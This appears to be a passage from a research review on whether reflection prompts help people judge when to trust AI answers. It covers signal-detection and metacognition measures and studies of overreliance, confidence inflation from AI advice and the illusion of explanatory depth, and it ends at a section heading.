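# Can reflection prompts teach people when to trust AI answers?

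## What calibrated trust means and how to measure it

A reflection prompt is any question, instruction or interface step that asks people to examine their own judgment before acting on an answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It may ask them to explain the answer in their own words, rate how sure they are, think of a reason the answer could be wrong, or decide alone before seeing the AI's answer. All of these prompts target metacognition, which is people's monitoring and control of their own thinking, including their sense of how likely they are to be right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, treat metacognition as a foundation of human decision-making, learning and communication.

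Such a prompt might help someone doing an ordinary web search. In January 2026 Google removed the AI-written summaries that appeared above its results for the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Guardian had found that the summaries listed many numbers with little context and took no account of a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*. The British Liver Trust, a health charity, objected that they also failed to mention that people with serious liver disease can get normal results. Someone checking their own test result against the list, which was in bold type, could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

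Most of Google's AI search summaries are right, which makes the wrong ones harder to deal with. The startup Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches for The New York Times and found the summaries accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report. Google disputed the result because the benchmark behind it contained errors. Each summary comes with the line "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." But in February the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the accurate summaries, so a reader who accepted only fully supported answers would have rejected more than half of the right ones. Readers who do not check have little to go on. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that users often take the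 fluency, length and speed of an AI's output as signs of its accuracy, and a wrong summary can have all of these.

The question is whether a reflection prompt helps people pick out wrong answers, or only makes them more suspicious of answers in general or less sure of themselves. This also matters outside the home. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. When the overseers are members of the public, this is lay oversight, which relies on people without specialist training to notice and stop AI errors.

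### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when its advice helps and keeping one's own judgment when it does not. Passi and colleagues trace overreliance to people underrating themselves or overrating the system, and underreliance to the opposite mistakes.

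*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance in this sense, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects good of them. Trust affects whether people intend to rely on a system, but so do deadlines and heavy workloads, so a person who distrusts a chatbot may still paste its answer into a report when pressed for time. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the AI's answers actually are.

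A single decision is a poor guide to whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person has been right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time. If unsure, the person is sensible to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Researchers would record that occasion as overreliance if they graded the outcome, but as appropriate reliance if they graded the strategy. Looking at many answers together reduces this problem, because a sensible strategy shows up in the overall results.

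### Discrimination and criterion

Langer and colleagues proposed applying signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, to people who look for inaccurate AI outputs. Suppose every AI answer leaves its reader with some doubt. Wrong answers leave more doubt on average, but some wrong answers read smoothly and some right ones look odd, so the amounts overlap. The reader rejects an answer when the doubt passes a certain level.

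Discrimination is the ability to tell wrong AI answers from right ones, regardless of how suspicious a person is in general. In the model, it is the distance between the average doubt caused by wrong answers and the average doubt caused by right ones. The criterion is how much doubt a person needs before rejecting an answer. A person can lower it overnight, for example after reading a news story about chatbots. They will then reject more answers, both right and wrong, without being any better at telling them apart.

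Both quantities come from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the person rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers that the person rejects. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ ("d prime") measures discrimination and c measures the criterion. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the person rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. A high c means the person rejects an answer only when they doubt it strongly. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use these formulas to score people who check an AI's draft, with a hit for each unsupported statement corrected and a false alarm for each true statement changed.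 Their institute is developing a similar commercial test. Some researchers instead count a hit when a person follows right advice, which leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c.

### One thousand answers

For example, a user might read 1,000 AI answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Without a reflection prompt, the user rejects 40 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones. The hit rate is 40/200, or 0.20, and z(0.20) is −0.84. The false-alarm rate is 40/800, or 0.05, and z(0.05) is −1.64. The difference between the two z-scores, d′, is about 0.8.

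Suppose two designers each add a reflection prompt. The user rejects 100 wrong answers under either prompt, but also rejects 168 right answers under Prompt A and 40 under Prompt B.

| | Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | Right answers rejected (of 800) | d′ | c | Answers handled correctly (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 800 |
| Prompt A | 100 | 168 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 732 |
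| Prompt B | 100 | 40 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 860 |

A user handles an answer correctly by accepting it when it is right or rejecting it when it is wrong. Both prompts reduced the number of wrong answers the user accepted from 160 to 100, so each designer could truthfully report the same drop in overreliance. Prompt A made the user more suspicious of every answer without changing discrimination (d′), and the user handled 68 fewer answers correctly than with no prompt. Prompt B doubled d′, and the user handled 60 more answers correctly than with no prompt.

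The user in the top row scores 800, the same as someone who accepted every answer without reading it. At a d′ of 0.8, with one answer in five wrong, checking barely helps. Under the bell-curve model, the best possible criterion brings this user to about 805, and any further gain has to come from better discrimination between right and wrong answers, not from being more or less suspicious.

These totals assume that a rejected right answer is a full loss, as bad as an accepted wrong one. Often it is not. A reader who distrusts a correct summary of a liver test and rings the surgery loses ten minutes, while a reader who accepts false reassurance may miss treatment. Compared with no prompt, Prompt A stops 60 more errors and costs 128 more right answers, so it comes out ahead wherever an accepted error does more than about 2.1 times the harm of a rejected right answer. Peh and colleagues give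 the general rule for where the best criterion lies:

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of accepting a right answer + cost of rejecting one) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing one)]

Readers should reject an answer when their level of doubt about it is at least β* times as likely to arise from a wrong answer as from a right one. With 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, β* is 4 if accepting a wrong answer matters as much as rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer matters four times as much, β* falls to 1 and readers should reject answers far more readily.

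A shift in criterion can therefore be useful, for instance where people accept medical answers too easily. But its value depends on the stakes, and the same prompt that protects a patient will waste the time of someone looking up a recipe. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers helps in both cases, provided the person sets the criterion to suit the stakes.

### Confidence

A prompt may also change how confident people are in their decisions without changing the decisions themselves. Confidence here means the probability a person states that their decision to accept or reject the AI's answer was correct. Psychologists examine two properties of it.

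Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of answers held with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts decisions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the decisions:

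ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N the number in all. The user with no prompt makes 800 correct decisions out of 1,000. If this user says "90% sure" every time, the expected calibration error is 0.10. A prompt that talks the user down to "80% sure" every time brings it to zero, and the user still accepts the same 160 wrong answers.

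Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones. A user who says "80% sure" for all 1,000 decisions and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. If the user instead says "60% sure" for each of the 800 correct decisions and "50% sure" for each of the 200 mistaken ones, the expected calibration error is a very poor 0.42, but the ratings separate right from wrong perfectly. Those ratings would be far more useful for deciding which answers to check again. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws the same distinction for confidence scores that an AI displays, explaining that poor calibration leads users to misread a score, while a score with zero sensitivity gives them no information about whether the answer is right. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), engineers can often fix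 an AI model's calibration after training by rescaling its confidence scores, but improving its sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

A common measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve. For each level of confidence, the curve plots the share of correct decisions held with at least that much confidence against the share of mistaken ones. Steyvers and Peters explain that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-3.5, an older language model, scored 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was still overconfident. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy are less dependable because, as Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition*, a habit of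 answering in one direction can distort them. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) stresses that the area under the curve has the advantage of ignoring whether someone tends to give high or low ratings overall.

The area also rises when people get better at the task, so Prompt B could raise it without improving self-knowledge. Researchers correct for this with meta-d′, which *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) defines as the d′ that would produce the observed confidence curve if people reported their confidence without noise. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ shows how much of the information behind a person's decisions is also reflected in their confidence.

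### What a trial has to include

Suppose an experimenter tests Prompts A and B on wrong AI answers only. The user of each prompt rejects 100 of the 200 answers, so the prompts look equally good. On right answers only, Prompt A looks harmful and Prompt B looks useless. The experimenter can tell the prompts apart only by testing them on both right and wrong answers, with a fair number of each. If there are only four wrong answers, a participant who spots all of them has a hit rate of 1 and an infinite d′. Peh and colleagues use the standard remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items before dividing. They also recommend estimating d′ across several tasks. The proportion of wrong answers matters too, since people may watch less closely for errors when they are rare.

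*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this point. It pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment and was wrong, people rejected its advice 80% of the time. When it contradicted them and was right, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time, a rejection rate of 66%. Those two rejection rates give a d′ of about 0.43. People mostly stuck to their first judgment. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, a prompt that made these people more suspicious would probably have made their decisions worse.

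Misinformation research has run into the same problem. *Bad News* is an online game that teaches players the techniques of manipulative news and is meant to make them resistant to it. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) recounts that one early evaluation showed players three true tweets along with the false ones but left the true ones out of its report. The psychologists Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed that experiment with the true tweets included, along with four other experiments. They found that players had become more willing to call things false but no better at telling false from true. For the evaluation with the missing tweets, *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) reports an effect on response bias (here called the criterion) of 0.47 standard deviations and an effect on discrimination of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The biggest sample, of more than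 14,000 players, showed a small gain in discrimination of 0.17 and a shift in bias of 0.40, but it had no control group.

The question is still open. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) reports two large experiments in which players became better at distinguishing manipulative from non-manipulative items, mainly because they rated misinformation as less reliable. Ratings of real news also fell in the first experiment. In the second, they fell for one set of items and rose for the other. The conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. With no prompt, the user in the 1,000-answer example rejects 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. Under Prompt A the gap is 29 points, although d′ is unchanged. A researcher who used the simple difference to measure discernment would conclude that Prompt A had nearly doubled it. An appropriate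 reliance ratio calls for the same caution because it combines both kinds of decision into one figure.

Researchers need to collect a confidence rating for each item. A single rating at the end of a session ("How sure were you overall?") can reveal general overconfidence, but it cannot show whether a person felt less sure on the items they got wrong. *Learning to Trust* (2026) similarly models a baseline level of trust separately from sensitivity to the confidence an AI displays, and finds that people adjust both, trial by trial, when they get feedback.

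Trust questionnaires cannot distinguish Prompt A from Prompt B, because a lower trust score after a prompt would fit both equally well. People also misreport what they do. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was wrong half the time. Those who said afterwards that they had always used the guidance had agreed with it on about 50 of the 80 faces. Participants' answers on individual faces are much more informative. On average, they went against 22.7 of the 40 wrong pieces of guidance and 9.7 of the 40 right ones, a d′ of roughly 0.87, which shows some skill at telling good guidance from bad. Their confidence ratings for each face reflected little of that skill, with meta-d′ only slightly above zero, at 0.13 when the guidance was labelled as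 coming from an AI and 0.09 when it was labelled as human.

### What the older psychology contributes

Most of the measures described above come from psychological research on calibration that predates chatbots. Steyvers and Peters report that feedback, encouragement to reason reflectively and training against particular biases can all make people's confidence better calibrated. That finding concerns people's confidence in their own answers, so such training could make their confidence ratings much more accurate without helping them spot a faulty AI summary.

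Research on learning centres on the judgment of learning, a person's prediction of how well they will later remember or perform what they have just studied. People base these predictions partly on how easy the material feels at the time, and a fluent AI answer feels easy whether or not it is right. Learning researchers also test what people can do later without help, which most studies of AI advice leave out.

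Research on explanation describes an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than their attempt to explain it shows. Asking users to explain an AI's answer may well expose a similar gap in their understanding. But people can fail to explain a right answer as easily as a wrong one. If they then reject both, the prompt has shifted their criterion, making them less willing to accept answers, without improving their discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

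Interface designers have drawn on this tradition for what they call cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before or while they see the AI's advice, such as deciding first or waiting. Deciding first gives people an answer to compare with the AI's, but also one to defend. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who already had their own answer kept it about two-thirds of the time when correct advice contradicted it.

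## What AI advice does to confidence when nobody prompts reflection

In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people had settled on an answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has no answer yet, and the sensible response may be to admit that. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI can answer for them.

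The researchers ran five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants typed their answers and could write "I don't know" or leave the box blank. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent an answer. For example, one of its replies described a boar's head on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix*, but the answer key lists a sea monster or a griffin.

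Each experiment randomly assigned who had access to the AI. Study 1a used the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later studies used stored replies, drawn at random from three per question. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Study 3 dropped the rating and repeated the payment rule on every question. Study 4 did the same but displayed the AI's reply automatically, like a search engine summary.

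| Study | Participants | AI reply | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | Stored, on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | Stored, on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | Stored, on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
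| | | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | Stored, automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Press accounts combined these results. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three pairs of numbers are in the paper, but they describe different groups of people. The fall from 44% to 3%, in Study 1b, was the largest of the five falls. The accuracy figures average the unpaid groups of Studies 2, 3 and 4. The confidence figures are mean ratings from the unpaid groups of Study 2, the only study that measured confidence. In those groups, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

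The average score of 9% is roughly what near-universal copying would produce. The answer key accepts "green" for the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and "green" was one of the 18 stored replies. The key also accepts "white" for a football kit, which a participant could have taken from a reply about white shirts with blue trim. Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%.

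People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the unpaid groups of Study 3, participants answered about 40% of all questions wrong without the AI and 88% wrong with it. Some must have accepted the AI's wrong answer when they had, or could have reached, the correct one.

The disappearance of "I don't know" answers can't explain much of the rise in confidence. People who have just declined to answer presumably rate their confidence low, so their absence could raise the average. But even if everyone who declined in Study 2 had rated their confidence at zero, those who answered without the AI would have averaged about 36, compared with 76 with the AI.

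### Paying for accuracy

Payment made people use the AI a little less. They asked for its advice on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Among people with the AI, accuracy rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three paid experiments. The AI's stored replies were the same with and without payment, so accuracy rose because people asked for them less or overrode them more. Without the AI, payment raised accuracy only in Study 2.

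Payment had a much smaller effect on how often people answered "I don't know". Among people with the AI, it made no reliable difference in Study 2 and raised the rate to only 8% in Study 3 and 7% in Study 4, while paid participants without the AI gave that answer to about 40% of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when the AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this. Payment added at most 9 percentage points in either group, so the large gap between the groups remained. Confidence among people with the AI also changed little, from 75.9 without payment to 73.5 with it.

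Under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the paid groups of Study 3, the answers people gave were right about 45% of the time without the AI and 17% of the time with it, so they answered slightly too often without the AI and far too often with it. At those rates, a participant would lose about 36 cents over six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it. The basic fee for taking part was £0.30, so the stakes were noticeable within the task but tiny compared with those of a medical or financial decision. The reward and penalty were always used together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

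### The limits of testing only wrong advice

Because the advice was nearly always wrong, following it was nearly always overreliance, so the experiments measure overreliance well. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the loss of "I don't know" cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The AI was indeed unreliable on these questions, but it is less clear that delegating to it was a poor strategy, because participants got no feedback and did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers tried in July 2026, all failed the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect an AI to know more about films than they do. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, it remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know"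 to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

These experiments cannot show whether participants could tell right AI answers from wrong ones. They measure how often people rejected wrong answers, but almost none of the AI's answers were right, so there is no usable measure of how often people rejected right ones. Paid participants may have become better at spotting the AI's errors or just more willing to ignore it, and the results would look the same. Pearson and colleagues could separate these possibilities because half of their guidance on faces was right. Their participants judged 66% of the faces correctly, about the same as the 67% that people had achieved without guidance in an earlier study.

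It is also unclear whether the AI changed how sure people need to be before they answer at all. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers this threshold, but people could also answer more often because the AI makes them more confident. For example, someone who answers whenever they feel at least 40% sure will start answering if the AI's reply raises their confidence from 30% to 76%, even if their threshold stays the same. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the confidence levels at which people with and without the AI switch from declining to answering.

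Study 2 also came close to testing a reflection prompt, since it repeatedly asked people how sure they were. People without the AI said "I don't know" less often than in any other study, and the researchers suspected that the confidence question encouraged guessing. People with the AI said it 1% to 2% of the time. Nothing suggests that the question made people more willing to admit ignorance, though the comparison is between separate experiments and people rated their confidence after each answer.

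### How people judge their own results

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) looked at advice of more ordinary quality. In the study, 246 people worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, with ChatGPT-4o open beside each one. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

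Participants using ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right on average but believed they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, so ChatGPT probably helped, although the comparison was not randomised. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it. Participants' confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on the problems they got right and 77 on those they got wrong. For most participants, confidence predicted whether an answer was right better than chance, but only weakly.

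Most of this overestimate was there before the task began. Participants predicted that they would get 16.0 problems right with ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone would get 16.5. Afterwards they estimated ChatGPT's score at 17.7, four points too high. Much of their apparent overconfidence in themselves could therefore be a mistaken belief about ChatGPT. Some of it may have nothing to do with AI, because they also thought they would have got 11.6 right without help, about two more than the earlier sample did. Using a statistical model fitted to both samples, Fernandes and colleagues estimated that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with AI as without.

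The published version adds a second experiment with 452 people, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people overestimated their scores even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

The result on AI literacy drew the most attention. Aalto University quotes researcher Robin Welsch as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". In the first experiment, the evidence for this comes from one of three parts of a questionnaire. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The parts on critical appraisal and practical use had correlations of 0.10 and 0.05, too small to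 distinguish from zero. People also rated their own knowledge, so someone who generally overrates themselves could score high on both AI literacy and overconfidence. The safer conclusion is that AI literacy did not help, since people who reported more of it were no better at judging their results, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right.

Random assignment gives firmer evidence that AI advice itself raises confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or no advice, and receiving it increased people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had deleted a key step from each AI plan. People who took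 or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. In an earlier experiment with 200 people, a notice beside the advice button had warned that AI can make mistakes and suggested checking important information.

AI use does not always distort self-assessment. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people in five groups, one without AI, to predict their scores on a six-item final test. Every group underestimated its score on average, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI but no other intervention. The differences between the five groups were small enough to be due to chance, as were the differences in how well confidence tracked correct answers. Predicting a test score is a different task from judging answers produced with a chatbot's help, which may be why the results differ from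 those of Fernandes and colleagues.

### What the model's probabilities reveal and its text does not

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and this probability is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much less accurately users judge answers as a result. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o with the models' usual explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

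Because the readers were rating the AI's answers and not their own decisions, the area under the curve measures discrimination here. It was about 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, where 0.5 is chance. Under the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.3 for the readers and 1.0 for the models. Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated how often the models were right.

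The choice of questions partly explains that overconfidence. The researchers picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so anyone expecting everyday accuracy would have overestimated the AI. The poor discrimination is harder to discount, although most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

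A second experiment varied the wording of the explanations, and those that began with "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, though their own answers did not become more accurate. Readers cannot learn that probability from the standard explanation, however hard they reflect on it.

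### Does fluency cause the confidence?

One proposed mechanism is that AI answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. A person trying to remember a turtle from a film searches their memory slowly and finds several possible answers or none. They take that effort as a sign that they don't know, so they check or decline to answer. A chatbot gives a single, complete answer in well-formed sentences, which takes little effort to read and brings no alternatives to mind. If wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones, people will accept more of both and find it harder to tell them apart.

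The "I don't know" experiments are consistent with this account but don't test it, because all the stored replies were fluent and there were no clumsy ones to compare them with. Marcoccia and colleagues list the account as one of three possible explanations, along with trust in AI and people seeing less downside in committing to an answer that is already there.

Steyvers and colleagues varied the text and found that long explanations made readers more confident than short ones, and short ones more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. This is good evidence that style can raise confidence without helping people to spot errors. Ease of reading is an unlikely cause, because a long explanation takes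 more effort to read than a single sentence. Koch's interpretation, that readers treat length as a sign of expertise, fits better. *Explaining Too Much?*, an experiment with 559 people solving similar reasoning problems, found a comparable pattern, in which summaries of the AI's reasoning increased trust but did not change performance.

The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues includes a rough measure of felt difficulty, and it does not support the account. Participants rated such problems 5.4 for difficulty before the task and 5.7 after solving them with ChatGPT, so the problems did not seem to get easier. This is weak evidence, because participants may have been rating the problems themselves rather than the experience of solving them with help.

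People also see AI as more confident than humans when there is no text to judge. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments. In most of them, people watched a human or an artificial agent make simple choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The two agents performed equally well, but observers rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. On a quiz about countries' populations, the ratings were 63 for an algorithm and 59 for a person. In another experiment, participants changed their own choice more often when an algorithm disagreed with them than when a person did. The difference in perceived confidence disappeared overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face, which people may not expect machines to do well.

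The last experiment tested that explanation directly. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, and participants still rated the first as more confident (59 against 55). This is better causal evidence than any so far for felt difficulty in AI use, although the effect was small and the algorithms' choices were much simpler than a chatbot's answers. To test fluency properly, researchers would need to show people the same right and wrong answers in both smooth and clumsy wording and ask how hard each question felt, as memory researchers have done with study material.

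The two explanations call for different remedies. If fluent text hides how hard a question is, asking people to attempt it themselves could show them. If people simply believe that AI is good at the task, they can examine their own thinking without questioning that belief. Seeing how often the AI is wrong may help them more. In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, the extra confidence that observers attributed to the robot was largest at the start and shrank as they watched it work.

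## Asking people to explain what they think they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, then at Yale University, showed that people often lose confidence in their understanding of an everyday object when they try to explain how it works. Their paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, named this the illusion of explanatory depth. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all from Yale, according to the encyclopedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with sample explanations of a crossbow to show what a 1, a 4 and a 7 looked like. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, outlines what came next:

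1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, then rated their understanding of those items again.
3. They answered a question about each item that required knowing the mechanism, and gave another rating.
4. They read an expert's explanation and rated their earlier understanding once more.

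People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations. Rozenblit and Keil then tried to make the illusion go away. *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a Skeptophilia blog post that quotes their paper, says they tested younger people and people with less education, and warned some participants in advance that they would have to explain the items. The warning made the drop smaller but did not remove it, so careless first ratings explain only part of it.

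The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and small or absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises the reasons Rozenblit and Keil proposed. People picture a device and mistake the picture for knowledge of how it works. They can name its main parts and assume they also understand what happens inside each one. They rarely practise giving explanations, and an explanation has no obvious point at which it is complete, whereas someone trying to name the capital of Peru knows almost at once whether they can.

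People also confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. If this confusion inflates people's first ratings of their understanding, a clearer question should lower those ratings. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found that first ratings were more accurate when the researchers directed people's attention to the mechanism.

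### How much of the drop comes from explaining

The basic effect is easy to reproduce. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people. All three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans in advance. Explaining may not cause the whole drop in ratings, however. Some of it may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to move towards the average when people rate again.

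In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this by having some participants explain one of six items and others explain nothing. All participants rated their understanding of all six items before and after. In the second and third experiments, those who explained nothing copied out a dull description of a bedroom between the ratings. The items were devices in the first two experiments, and the third also included snow, earthquakes and economic policy.

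| Experiment | Between the two ratings | People | Rating before | Rating after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained the item they were rating | 240 | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| | Explained a different item | 240 | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Explained the item they were rating | 156 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| | Explained a different item | 156 | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| | Copied text | 172 | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
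| 3 | Explained the item they were rating | 119 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| | Explained a different item | 119 | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| | Copied text | 145 | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People rated their understanding lower even after only copying text. In the second experiment, explaining a device lowered ratings by 0.17 points more than copying did, which was barely significant on a one-sided test. In the third, the difference was 0.06 points. The groups were uneven in size, probably because some people quit when they had to write an explanation. However, Meyers and colleagues point out that the effects were smaller in the experiment with the greater imbalance.

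More surprisingly, people who had tried to explain a zipper also felt they knew less about helicopters and, in the third experiment, about snow. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson criticised the use of a single page for all the second ratings, which let participants easily compare them. But in Wilson's own experiment, where people explained six devices and rated twelve, ratings also fell for the unexplained devices, and by more than for the explained ones. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained after a week.

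Explaining something seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in general. If it worked only by exposing particular gaps, ratings should have fallen mainly for the item that people had tried to explain. This general modesty may be a fair correction if people overrate themselves on everything. It would reduce their calibration error, but it would not show them which of their beliefs were mistaken. There is also some evidence of a more specific effect. Wilson reports earlier work from the same laboratory in which the completeness of people's explanations, and the number of causal links in them, predicted how far their ratings fell.

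People are also rating their own understanding, not the quality of anyone's advice. Someone who feels ignorant may become more willing to follow an expert. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had tried to explain something revised their economic opinions more when they learned what professional economists thought than when they learned what the public thought. This happened even when they had explained how a helicopter takes off, which has nothing to do with economics. If users see an AI system as the expert, asking them to explain a topic could make them accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

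### Explaining political policies

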